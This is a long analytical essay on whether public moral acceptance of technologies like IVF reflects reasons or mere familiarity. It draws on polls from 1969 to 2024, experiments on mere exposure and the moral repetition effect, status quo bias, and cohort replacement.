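# Whether moral acceptance of new technologies follows reasons or familiarity

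## Two explanations of why people come to accept a technology

Public opinion on a new technology often moves from condemnation to acceptance within a generation or less. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans said that producing "test-tube babies" was "against God's will". By August 1978, days after the first such birth, 60 percent told Gallup that they favored in vitro fertilization (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*).

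One explanation is that people learned something. A verdict (a judgment that a practice is morally acceptable or wrong) is reasons-tracking when it changes because of arguments or evidence about whether the practice is right, and would not have changed without them. For example, a woman who opposes IVF because she expects the children to be sickly drops her objection after reading that they are healthy. The other explanation is habituation, in which a reaction weakens through repeated encounters alone. The woman's neighbor recoils at the phrase "test-tube baby", but after hearing it on television for ten years he notices that he no longer recoils, even though he has learned nothing new about the children. Psychologists have documented a related pattern, the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like a neutral thing more after encountering it repeatedly.

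The same question arises with much smaller inventions. A philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, expected the public to worry less about Spectacles, glasses with a camera, than it had about the earlier Google Glass. She left open whether people would have morally relevant reasons to worry less or would only have grown more comfortable with being on camera.

A rise in approval over time cannot show which explanation is right, because people gain both evidence about a technology and exposure to it as the years pass. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, a review of twenty years of Australian polls, put support for IVF for infertile married couples at 77 percent in 1981 and 86 percent in 2001. Over those two decades, Australians could see a growing number of healthy children born through IVF, and they also heard about it repeatedly. Ronald Bailey's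 column in *Reason*, which coined "yuck-to-yippee" for this kind of curve, contains both explanations without choosing between them. He predicts that people will accept genetic enhancement once it is "safe and effective", which is a prediction about evidence. He also quotes with approval a professor who wrote in 1965 that people would come to take the contraceptive pill for granted just as they had adjusted to the television set and the automobile, which is a prediction about habit.

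Technologies can also alter the moral standards by which people judge them, which philosophers of technology call technomoral change. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring techno-moral change*, proposed writing scenarios of future moral controversies so that the public could consider how its own morality might shift when deliberating about a technology. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, wrote that an emerging technology can destabilize the norms people need to discuss whether it is desirable. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, looked for such a shift in online discussions of Google Glass, where people were working out new meanings of privacy. Technomoral change can happen through reasons or through familiarity. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, a pragmatist account, holds that people sometimes have to revise their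 values to deal with new moral problems, which is close to reasons-tracking. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes something nearer to habit, in which a screen that puts certain alerts first can gradually become operators' model of how the work is supposed to go.

### What has to change for a verdict to change

Surveys and commentators often conflate four things that can change independently. A verdict is a judgment about right and wrong, liking is a matter of taste or comfort, and use is what people do. Endorsement is a verdict that a person would still hold after considering the relevant facts, the arguments and how they came to hold it.

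A couple who dislike everything about a fertility clinic may still think the treatment perfectly moral and go through with it, while a devout person may use it despite thinking it wrong. In Gallup's 1978 survey, 60 percent favored IVF but only 53 percent said they would undergo it if they wanted a child and could have one no other way, so some people who favored it would not use it themselves. Favoring IVF does not necessarily mean judging it moral, since a person can favor it because it is useful. Gallup first included the moral question in its annual Values and Beliefs poll in May 2024, when 82 percent called IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent called it morally wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

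Telephone polls of this kind record the view a respondent has now. They don't measure endorsement, because nobody takes her through the evidence or asks where her view came from. This matters for the dispute because the mere exposure effect is a finding about liking. To explain moral acceptance, a defender of the habituation hypothesis has to show that repetition also changes moral judgments.

### Four tests

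The timing of changes in approval can help distinguish the two explanations. If people track reasons, approval should jump when evidence arrives and stay fairly flat in between, however often they hear about the technology. If they habituate, approval should climb with the number of encounters, whether or not those encounters carry any news. This test is hard to apply because important evidence tends to come with enormous publicity. By August 1978, Gallup found, 93 percent of Americans had heard or read about the English baby conceived by IVF, and most could describe the procedure with reasonable accuracy. Anyone whose opinion changed that month had just received both new evidence (a living child) and heavy exposure. A better case would be a follow-up study that settled a particular fear after the public had already spent years hearing about the technology. Slow change is also ambiguous,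 since a good argument can take a decade to reach most people.

Selective acceptance is harder to explain by habituation. Most technologies have several uses and draw several objections, and a given piece of evidence will answer only some of those objections. LeRoy Walters surveyed the literature on IVF for the Ethics Advisory Board, a US government panel, in the appendix to its inquiry, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). He ranked twelve issues by how often writers raised them. Risk to the resulting child came first, the moral status of the early embryo second, and the naturalness or artificiality of the method ninth. A run of healthy births is evidence about the risk to the child, but it doesn't address the belief that a discarded embryo was a human being with a claim to protection, or that conception belongs inside the body.

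If people respond to reasons, approval should rise for the uses whose objections have been answered and stall for the others. If they respond to familiarity, approval should rise for whatever uses they keep encountering, whether or not the objections have been answered. Walters also described a practice that would answer part of the worry about embryos. Clinics could fertilize one egg per attempt and freeze the rest unfertilized, which would remove much of the need to discard embryos. An opponent who softened after clinics adopted this practice would be responding to a reason. If she softened while clinics went on discarding embryos as before, familiarity would be the likelier explanation unless she had some other argument. One weakness of this test is that people encounter some uses more than others. They meet children conceived through IVF, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory sees an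 embryo discarded, so a gap in approval between the two could reflect unequal familiarity.

Researchers can also compare people at a given moment to see whether the informed or the merely exposed accept a technology first. Informed people know the outcomes and have heard the objections, while merely exposed people have met the technology many times but could not say much about it. In practice, knowledge and exposure often go together. *Increased Length of Awareness of Assisted Reproductive Technologies Fosters Positive Attitudes*, a survey of women, links longer awareness of these treatments to greater acceptance. But a woman who has known about IVF for twenty years has had more time both to learn about it and to get used to it. Researchers would need to measure factual knowledge and frequency of contact separately, and even then, people who already approve of a technology may be more inclined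 to read about it.

The last test is whether acceptance falls when good evidence of harm appears. It should fall if people accepted the technology because of evidence that it was safe, but not if they were merely used to it. A fall in approval is therefore quite informative, provided the evidence concerned the technology itself and people were not following a change in fashion. Steady approval is less informative, because people may not have heard about the evidence, may have had decent grounds to doubt it, or may have depended on the technology too heavily to judge it impartially.

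### Other causes of a rising curve

If approval of a technology does not follow reasons, it may still have several causes other than habituation, the most obvious being self-interest. A couple who learn that they are infertile gain a strong motive to approve of IVF, and so do their parents. If self-interest were the main cause, approval should rise first among people who expect to benefit and lag among everyone else, regardless of how much they know about the technology or how often they have encountered it.

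People who conform respond to what they believe others think, so a headline about a poll can raise their approval of a technology even if they learn nothing new about it and have no further contact with it. Losing trust in an authority can also change people's views, and this is easy to mistake for a response to argument. Kiefer recounts that in July 1978 Thomas Kelly, general secretary of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, objected that the ability to alter conception gave science no moral right to do so. Some Catholics presumably shared his view because the bishops held it. If they later stopped trusting the bishops over an unrelated matter, they might drop the objection too, though nobody had rebutted it.

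A change in question wording can create an apparent trend even when nobody has changed their mind. Medical Xpress (2017) reported a significant decrease from the 28 percent of Americans who opposed IVF in 1978 to the 12 percent who told the Pew Research Center in 2013 that using it was morally wrong. Pew had asked for a moral judgment. Gallup in 1978 had included a reason with each answer, asking people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favored it because it would give children to couples who could not otherwise have them. The two percentages measure different things, so the sixteen-point difference between them does not measure moral change.

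Differently worded polls can give very different results within a single year. In May 2024, 43 percent of Americans told Gallup that destroying frozen embryos from IVF was morally wrong. That July, AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that only a quarter favored making this illegal, while four in ten were neither for nor against. AP-NORC had asked about a law and had offered a middle answer, and either difference could account for much of the gap. There is also doubt about whether the public changed its mind on test-tube babies. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns on human biotechnology, argues that commentators who describe such a change have rewritten history, since the reaction in 1978 was fascination and approval from the start. The 1969 Harris figure is some evidence against that, but Harris asked about God's will, which was also a different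 question from Gallup's.

### When the public changes and people do not

The remaining rival explanation is cohort replacement, in which a population's opinion changes because older people die and younger people with other views take their place. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, complained that discussions of public opinion tend to overlook this possibility, and showed how to use repeated surveys to separate its effect from that of people changing their minds. For example, pollsters could ask adults in 1975 and again in 1995 whether some technology is morally acceptable.

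| | Share of adults, 1975 | Approve, 1975 | Share of adults, 1995 | Approve, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1950 | 80% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Born in 1950 or later | 20% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| All adults | 100% | 36% | 100% | 58% |

Approval rises by 22 points. If each cohort's approval had stayed at its 1975 level and only the shares had changed, total approval would have been 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48, so replacement accounts for 12 points of the rise. If the shares had stayed at their 1975 levels and only approval within each cohort had changed, the total would have been 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46, so changed minds account for 10 points. The parts add up to exactly 22 because approval rose by the same amount in both cohorts. If it had risen by 20 points instead of 10 in the younger cohort, total approval would have risen by 28: 12 from replacement, 12 from changed minds, and 4 left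 over because the cohort whose approval rose most also grew. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* applies this split to support for laws against interracial marriage, where replacement and changed minds both contributed to the decline and the leftover term was negligible.

The share of opinion change that comes from cohort replacement in real data depends on the subject. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) compared two models of adult belief: "settled dispositions", in which people mostly keep the views they form in youth, and "active updating", in which they continue to revise them. They took 56 questions from the World Values Survey, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and fitted two regressions to each. One predicted answers from year of birth alone, and the other also let each cohort's answers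 change over time. They then divided the variance explained by the first regression by the variance explained by the second. A ratio near 1 means that year of birth alone explains nearly as much as the fuller model. In their idealized illustrations, the ratio was 0.98 when cohorts' views never changed and 0.07 when all cohorts started with the same views and changed together.

Topics that are hard to talk about had higher ratios. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that beliefs about these topics may be too central to a person's worldview to be revised, and that people who avoid a subject seldom find out what others think of it. Contested medical and reproductive technologies may well follow the same pattern, though this extrapolates from their result. Their surveys questioned different people each time, so they could not observe individuals changing their minds, and their method does not separate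 the effects of aging from the effects of events.

If much of the change in opinion came from younger people replacing older ones, that would count against the idea that argument or exposure converted many adults. It would not explain why the younger cohort approves. Someone born in 1985 may approve of IVF because she learned in school that the children are healthy, or because she grew up with IVF and never found it strange. She would give a pollster the same answer in either case.

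## Experiments on repetition, exposure and the status quo

Experiments can separate the effects of exposure from those of evidence, which opinion polls can't do. Researchers show people some items more often than others, tell them nothing new about any of them, and compare the ratings. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments like this, but nearly all of them test liking, and far fewer test judgments of right and wrong. Other experiments don't use repetition and tell people only that a practice already exists, or has existed for a long time.

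### Repetition and liking

The social psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere exposure effect in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). In one experiment, students pronounced invented words they believed were Turkish. Each word came up 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and he varied the number assigned to each word so that pleasant-sounding words would not distort the result. He then told the students that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was. They guessed better meanings for the words they had pronounced more often. He found the same pattern with characters that looked Chinese and with photographs of men's faces, where students rated how much they thought they would like the man. Much of the gain came in the first few showings.

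Participants in these experiments did not learn what the words meant or what the men were like, so such information could not have improved their ratings. Zajonc later suggested, however, that an animal that repeatedly encounters something without being harmed is learning that it is safe.

Exposure has a reliable but modest effect on liking. *Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two, so exposure accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in liking. The effect was stronger for brief exposures than for long ones, and for complex images than for simple ones. *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya et al., 2017) fitted 268 curves to data from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repetition, levels off and then falls as people get bored.

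Zajonc wanted items that his students had no feelings about, so his results may not apply to a technology that most of the public condemns. *Drive and Predisposition as Factors in the Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Brickman et al., 1972) reports that people who disliked a set of abstract paintings from the start liked them even less after seeing them repeatedly. If the same held for technologies, an American who thought in 1969 that test-tube babies were against God's will would have grown more hostile with every news report. The habituation hypothesis therefore needs a different mechanism, one that weakens a negative reaction.

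### Repetition and moral judgment

Most of the evidence that repetition can soften a moral judgment comes from Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, and his collaborators. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities, some recruited online and others residents of a city. Participants read descriptions of misdeeds and later rated the same descriptions along with new ones. They judged the repeated misdeeds less unethical and less deserving of punishment, a result called the moral repetition effect.

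Effron found the effect for the sharing of fake news, real and hypothetical business wrongdoing, various everyday wrongs, and violations of moral foundations, which are basic moral concerns such as harm, fairness and purity. This range matters because objections to new technologies are also mixed. Some people worry about injury to a child, and others feel that a procedure defiles something.

Effron favors the explanation that repeated exposure dulls people's emotional response. People felt less negative about a misdeed they had already read about, and those who felt less negative judged it less harshly. Another explanation, based on social norms, is that someone who keeps hearing about an act may conclude that it is common, and therefore not so bad. Effron found only mixed support for this. For a technology such as IVF, the social norms explanation would mean that people become more accepting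 because they infer, perhaps correctly, that it is common, whereas fading alarm would change their judgment without any inference.

When Effron told participants to base their moral judgments on reason and not on emotion, the repetition effect disappeared, even though he gave them no new facts about the misdeeds. This is the most useful result for the dispute between reasons and familiarity, because it suggests that people can discount a faded feeling when prompted to think about their grounds. It also gives a practical reason to distrust quick answers. A respondent who answers a telephone survey in a few seconds is probably closer to the uninstructed participants, while an ethics committee member who must write down her grounds is closer to the instructed ones. But people who follow an instruction to be rational for a few minutes in an experiment may not do so when a neighbor mentions a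 fertility clinic. The result also does not show whether the first, angrier judgment was the better one.

### Two weeks of text messages

In Effron's experiments, people rated the misdeeds minutes after first reading about them, without distractions. In ordinary life, days may pass between encounters, and a faded reaction can recover in the meantime. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect would still occur in everyday conditions.

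Researchers texted American adults five headlines a day for 15 days, at two-hour intervals, and paid them a few cents to reply with how interesting each one was. Some headlines described invented corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby or a company selling headphones that exploded in a man's ear. On day 16, 607 people rated how unethical the behavior was in sixteen such headlines, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight were new, and participants had already received the other eight between one and fifteen times. The final survey counted as one more viewing.

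Participants rated new wrongdoings 80.85 on average and repeated ones 79.40. A statistical model that allowed for differences among people and headlines estimated the effect of repetition at 1.43 points, about half the 3-point drop that Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines and fewer viewings. Only three of the 607 participants guessed that the study concerned exposure and moral judgment, so it is unlikely that many tailored their answers to what the experimenters wanted.

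An earlier experiment of Effron's had raised a doubt about the mechanism. Judgments softened between the first and second reading, but between the second and the sixth they did not soften detectably further. If anger fades with repetition, six readings ought to do more than two. Pillai and colleagues used a wider range, from one viewing to sixteen, and found that judgments kept softening but by less and less. Their fitted curve is

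rating = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(number of viewings)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives 80.8 for one viewing, 80.3 for two, 79.7 for four, 79.2 for eight and 78.6 for sixteen. Every doubling takes off the same half a point or so (0.80 × ln 2 ≈ 0.55), which means that going from eight viewings to sixteen has no more effect than going from one to two.

The participants also reported how angry each behavior made them and how unusual it seemed. Lower anger statistically accounted for 0.97 points of the softening, and a sense that the behavior was less unusual accounted for 0.25. The social-norms explanation therefore had a little more support here than in Effron's work, but it still accounted for less of the softening than anger did. These figures are correlational, because the experimenters controlled how often people saw a headline but not their anger. A person may feel less angry because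 she has already decided that the act is not so bad.

### Repetition also makes claims more believable

The same participants rated how likely each headline was to be true. All the headlines were false, but new ones averaged 47.3 out of 100 and repeated ones 51.1. Psychologists call this rise in belief the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as robust across kinds of content and ages from 5 to 80. In the text-message experiment, belief rose by about one point with each doubling of viewings, roughly twice as fast as condemnation fell.

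Pillai and colleagues found a weak link between believing a headline and judging the act it described slightly less harshly, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. One might have expected the two effects to work against each other instead, since a baby slapped in real life ought to upset people more than one slapped in a made-up story. The researchers suggest that people who want to see the world as just have more reason to excuse a real wrong than a fictional one.

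For technologies, repetition's effect on belief may matter more than its effect on condemnation. A man who tells a pollster that he accepts IVF because the children are healthy has given a good reason, but he may believe it only because he has heard it often. In that case, he would have believed a false claim about their health just as readily. Asking people why they changed their minds will not show whether repetition produced the belief. It helps to ask what they know about the evidence, or to look at what happened when the claims they kept hearing turned out to be wrong. Repetition can also work against acceptance. People who hear for years that a technology harms children will probably come to believe it, whatever the follow-up studies find.

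### How far the effect generalizes

Effron is an author of both papers on the moral effect, but other researchers have also reported it. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of wrong. They showed Americans flattering stereotypes, such as that women are nurturing or Italians family-oriented, for two seconds each. They then explained the harm in judging individuals by such generalizations and asked 90 people how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the group. Wrongness ratings averaged 44.2 out of 100 for new stereotypes and 42.1 for those the participants had just seen. The evidence was fairly weak by the researchers' own Bayesian analysis, in which the data were 2.4 times as likely if repetition made a difference as if it made none. Still, the fall is about the size that Effron's work would predict.

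The source of the repetition matters too, because news of a scandal usually reaches people through several outlets and acquaintances, which signals that others are paying attention. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that repeated news makes readers' moral judgments milder by dulling their feelings, but also harsher by suggesting that the act has become infamous. In five experiments with 3,939 participants, they found signs of both effects, though the dulling effect was usually stronger. When they told participants that each familiar wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer made their judgments milder.

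When people hear about a new technology mainly from those condemning it, they get both the dulling effect of repetition and the signal of infamy, and these results suggest the two may cancel out. Hearing about it mainly through ordinary use dulls their reaction without the infamy. Repetition should therefore increase acceptance more for a technology that is no longer controversial than for one in the middle of a public fight. That makes it a poor explanation of why the fight ended, though it could help explain why the matter stayed settled.

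The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* also reports an experiment on whether an audience affects the softening. Half of 807 British participants imagined that their ratings would appear on social media, and the other half were told that their answers were confidential. The softening was 3.9 points in the social media group and 2.3 in the confidential group, a difference just short of statistical significance, although Brady and Effron had expected it to be smaller in public. Because the softening also appeared in private, it is hard to explain as people adjusting their answers to please an audience.

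*The Role of Mere Exposure Effect on Ethical Tolerance* (Weeks and colleagues, 2005) compared people who had encountered certain situations at work with people who had not. It used sixteen short descriptions of questionable business decisions and surveyed two different sets of respondents eight years apart. In the earlier survey, people who had encountered a situation were more tolerant of the decision in 12 of the 16 cases. In the later survey, they were more tolerant in 9 cases, all of them among the original 12.

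That consistency is impressive, and the exposure was real, but nobody assigned these people to their situations. Someone with relaxed views about padding expense accounts may end up in a firm where people do it, may notice it more often, or may have done it himself and need to excuse it. He may also have learned something, for example that everyone involved tacitly consents to a practice that looks like theft from outside. Weeks and colleagues took the pattern as support for mere exposure, but these explanations fit it equally well. The text-message experiment rules them out through random assignment, though the exposure it provides is much more limited.

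### Approval of whatever already exists

A technology that has been around for a generation is both familiar and part of the status quo, and people may approve of it for the second reason even if they seldom encounter it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named this preference for existing arrangements in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a very risky one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In another version, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of these, and the student could move it at negligible cost. Students tended to choose an investment more often when the money was already in it.

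The finding of status quo bias has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original decision problems with American participants and found the bias in three. The bias is also one proposed explanation for default effects in organ donation.

Keeping an investment is not a moral judgment, though, and a person may do it out of laziness without thinking the investment good. *The Existence Bias* (Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall, 2009) came closer to measuring moral judgment by asking people for evaluations. In one experiment, students rated a university degree requirement more favorably when they thought it was the existing rule than when they thought it was the alternative. In another, people found a galaxy shape more attractive when told that more galaxies had it. Nobody can choose, join or benefit from a galaxy shape, so habit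 and self-interest are unlikely explanations.

Age seems to add to the effect. In *Longer Is Better* (2010), Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall told people that acupuncture had existed for 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years, and people rated it more favorably the older they were told it was. Viewers also thought better of a painting if they believed it dated from 1905 rather than 2005. The acupuncture ratings could be reasonable, since patients who have used a treatment for two thousand years have had time to discover its faults. That reasoning works less well for the painting, which looked the same whatever its date.

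Two experiments tested moral judgments. Crandall and colleagues (2009), in *Status Quo Framing Increases Support for Torture*, told American adults that the harsh interrogation of detainees was either new or a long-standing practice of US forces. Those told it was long-standing supported it more. Blanchar and Eidelman (2013), in *Perceived System Longevity Increases System Justification and the Legitimacy of Inequality*, found that people regarded India's caste system as more legitimate when they believed it was older.

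These results are harder to dismiss than the repetition findings, because a single sentence about the practice's age was enough to produce them, without repeated exposure. But that sentence also makes them ambiguous, because a reader who learns that an army has used a method for decades might infer that officers found it effective or that courts had allowed it. Those are poor reasons for approving of torture, but they are inferences from a fact, and an informed person could argue the reader out of them. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's Reversal Test, a method for detecting status quo bias in arguments about human enhancement, is meant to separate such inferences from mere attachment to the way things are.

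### How large a change repetition could produce

The moral experiments all use a scale from 0 to 100, so the table can show their results side by side. Its figures for Effron's two most comparable experiments come from the supplement by Brady and Effron, who pooled the two experiments.

| Study | How people met the act again | Participants | Fall in condemnation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
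| Effron, two experiments pooled | The same headline in one sitting | 1,261 | 3.1 |
| *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, supplement | The same headline from another social-media user | 807 | 3.1 |
| *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, supplement | A headline from another news outlet | 1,003 | 1.9 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | The same stereotype in one sitting | 90 | 2.1 |
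| Pillai and colleagues | Text messages over 15 days | 607 | 1.4 |

A fall of 3 points from around 80 leaves people thinking the act is very wrong. But opinion polls usually ask whether something is acceptable or wrong, and a small shift in ratings could change the answer of anyone near the line between the two. How many people would change their answer depends on how widely their ratings differ. The variances that Brady and Effron published for their two supplementary experiments imply that different people's ratings of the same headline had a standard deviation of about 28 points. Suppose that the ratings follow a bell curve and that everyone who rates an act above some fixed line calls it wrong.

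If the public is evenly divided, a fall of 3.1 points in the average rating would then lead about 4 percent of people to stop condemning the act, and a fall of 1.4 points would lead about 2 percent to do so. If 90 percent condemn it initially, fewer people are close to switching, and about 88 percent still condemn it after a fall of 3.1 points. For condemnation to drop from 70 percent to 30 percent, the average rating would have to fall by about 29 points, more than nine times the largest effect in the table.

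This calculation is rough, and its weakest part is the 28-point spread. Some of that spread is day-to-day noise in the numbers people type, and lasting disagreement between them may be much smaller. If the true spread were half as large, the laboratory effect would move about 9 percent of an evenly divided public, and a reversal from 70 to 30 percent would take a shift of about 15 points, still almost five times the largest measured effect.

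Further repetition doesn't close the gap. On the curve from the text-message experiment, a fall of 15 points would take about 27 doublings, or more than a hundred million viewings of the same headline. The curve is unreliable so far beyond the sixteen viewings it is based on, but its shape suggests that many small effects won't add up to a large one over the years.

A defender of habituation can reasonably reply that a headline is a weak substitute for direct experience. Therapists who treat phobias get large and lasting reductions in fear by having patients handle the spider or ride the elevator. Someone who lives next door to a child conceived through IVF, and sees the child every day for ten years, might lose much more of her unease than any text message could remove. That seems right, but she also learns that the child is healthy and that the parents love it. Richer encounters provide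 more evidence, so the kinds of exposure most likely to change a verdict are also the ones in which the effect of familiarity is hardest to isolate.

She might also object to the choice of wrongs. People have excellent reasons to condemn slapping a baby, and those reasons remain when the anger fades. An objection to a new technology may consist of little except unease, in which case people would have little reason to keep objecting once the unease had gone. In the stereotype experiment, participants began below the middle of the scale, and condemnation still fell by only two points. But they had just read an explanation of why stereotyping is wrong, which gave them a reason to keep condemning it. A better test would expose people repeatedly, over months, to a practice they find disturbing but can't say what is wrong with, without giving them new information about it.

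Small effects could also grow through conformity, if familiarity changed the views of 4 percent of the public and others followed. The experiments measured people one at a time, so they don't show how often this happens. Where it does, conformity would cause most of the change, and familiarity would only start it.

Repetition is least useful for explaining cohort replacement. The moral repetition effect is a weakening of a first reaction, and a person who grew up with IVF may never have had that reaction. The existence and longevity experiments fit her case better, because they concern people who view a practice more favorably when it is already in place. Their results imply that she would approve of IVF more than an otherwise similar person who believed it had been invented last year, even if both had heard of it equally often and knew the same facts about the children born through it.

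## In vitro fertilization: opinion before and after the first birth

IVF treats couples who cannot conceive, often because the woman has damaged fallopian tubes. A doctor removes an egg from her ovary, a laboratory worker fertilizes it with sperm in a dish, and the doctor places the embryo in her uterus. Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynecologist in Oldham, took about a decade to make this work. The University of Cambridge's *The first 'test-tube baby'* dates the first early human embryo they grew outside the body to 1969 and their first implantation to 1976. Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by IVF, on July 25, 1978.

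Before the first IVF birth, nobody could have met a child conceived this way. Pollsters asked Americans about the idea nine years before the birth and again within two weeks of it, which makes IVF a good case for the timing test.

### Opinion before the birth

The story of a great reversal in opinion starts with the 1969 Harris poll, for which *Reason* gives no percentages. In *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, Weber quotes a fuller account of what appears to be the same poll, in which more than half of American adults believed that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will and would "encourage promiscuity". Weber adds that the same poll in 1978 found 60 percent in favor of making IVF available to anyone who wanted it.

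That last claim is probably a mix-up. Sixty percent is Gallup's figure for August 1978, and Gallup asked about a husband and wife, not about anyone who wanted the treatment. The 1969 question may also have covered three practices at once, which would make it even less comparable with Gallup's. Opinion may well have changed a lot in those nine years, but we can't measure the change by comparing these two polls.

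It is also unclear how firmly people held their views in 1969. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to a House subcommittee, observed that the loudest criticism came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the public had not yet objected in any concerted way. It also described a public reaction to each new advance that bordered on fear. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board in 1978 that concern had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites until news of the Brown pregnancy broke. If he was right, many people who answered the Harris poll in 1969 had hardly thought about the matter, and their answers could later change without much argument or familiarity.

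According to the American Experience documentary *Test Tube Babies*, the press coined "test tube baby" in 1944, after researchers in Boston fertilized a human egg. Many infertile women wrote to the laboratory asking for the treatment. After the phrase had been in use for twenty-five years, most Americans still told Harris that such babies were against God's will, though nobody knows how often they had heard the phrase.

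The Congressional Research Service listed objections from the time, including worries that doctors knew too little about the risks to avoid "gross deformities", and about what would happen to defective embryos and how the technique might change people's view of human nature. Henig recalls in the documentary that people really believed handling eggs and sperm in a dish could damage chromosomes and "create monsters", and that even animal tests would not settle the question. A healthy child would be evidence against that belief, but not against the other objections.

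### Two surveys in the first two weeks

Gallup interviewed American adults from August 4 to 7, 1978, when Louise Brown was less than two weeks old. Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 American women from August 4 to 6 for *Parents Magazine*. The Ethics Advisory Board reprinted both surveys in the appendix to its inquiry.

Gallup found 60 percent in favor, 27 percent opposed and 13 percent without an opinion. (Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* gives 28 percent opposed.) Harris found 52 percent of women approving, 24 percent disapproving and 24 percent unsure.

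Gallup's wording probably raised the approval figure. Interviewers first explained that the doctor had fertilized the egg with sperm from the woman's husband, and that the embryo grew inside her and "was born like other babies". They then offered one answer opposing the procedure as unnatural and one favoring it for people who want a child, and neither answer mentioned the risk of birth defects.

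Framing made a large difference in Harris's results. In the same interview, 52 percent of the women approved of the procedure, but 85 percent thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Wording alone could therefore produce a 33-point change between two polls taken years apart, which is another reason to be careful with the 1969 figure.

Harris also asked the women for their reasons and let them answer in their own words. Among those who approved, 61 percent said the procedure benefited people who wanted children, 31 percent said it gave them an alternative, and 11 percent said the choice should belong to the couple. Among those who disapproved, 47 percent said it was unnatural and 30 percent gave moral or religious reasons, while others feared the risks. The women who approved mostly cited consequences, unlike most of those who disapproved. Louise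 Brown's health had no bearing on the objection that her conception was unnatural.

When Harris asked directly about risk, 63 percent of the women would have prohibited the procedure until further testing had determined its effect on birth defects, and only 24 percent wanted it available at once. Since 85 percent wanted it available to infertile married couples, at least 48 percent must have held both views (85 + 63 − 100). These women would accept IVF for infertile couples if it turned out to be safe. This is what one would expect if their acceptance followed reasons, although it is easy for a respondent to agree that doctors should do more tests.

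### Did understanding produce approval?

Gallup called understanding of the procedure "a key" to these attitudes. It had asked people who knew of the birth to explain how doctors had done it, and 42 percent gave a full and correct account. Among people who could explain the procedure, 75 percent favored it, compared with 53 percent of those who could not.

Informed people were more accepting of IVF than people who had only heard the news, which seems to support the view that acceptance follows reasons. But more educated people tended to be both better informed and more approving, so education could explain the difference.

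| Schooling | Could explain the procedure fully (of those who had heard of it) | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 55% | 74% | 18% |
| High school | 41% | 61% | 26% |
| Grade school | 18% | 30% | 51% |

By a rough calculation, education could account for about 8 points of the 22-point gap. The calculation assumes that 30 percent of the sample had been to college, 53 percent had gone no further than high school and 17 percent no further than grade school. These assumed shares reproduce Gallup's national figures for awareness, understanding and approval to within a point. People who could explain the procedure were more likely to have been to college. If knowledge itself made no difference, so that everyone with the same schooling was equally likely to approve, about 64 percent of them would have favored the procedure, compared with about 57 percent of the rest.

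That leaves about 14 points to be explained by knowledge and by factors that Gallup's tables don't separate, such as income, age and churchgoing. People's opinions may also have affected how much they knew. A woman who hoped to have a child by IVF would have read the newspaper story more closely than a man who found IVF distasteful. I wouldn't put much weight on the remaining gap, but it is in the direction we would expect if moral acceptance follows reasons.

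Differences by age are harder to explain by habituation. In Gallup's survey, 71 percent of people under 30 favored IVF, compared with 47 percent of those aged 50 and over. Harris found the same pattern among women. Older people were the least accepting, even though they had had decades longer to get used to the phrase "test-tube baby", but they may have started with a stronger aversion.

Self-interest can explain part of this, because younger people had more use for the treatment. Harris found that 66 percent of women who planned to have children approved, compared with 52 percent of all women. Other results fit self-interest less well. Men favored IVF about as often as women did, and parents, who had already managed to have a child, favored it more often than people with none (66 to 54 percent).

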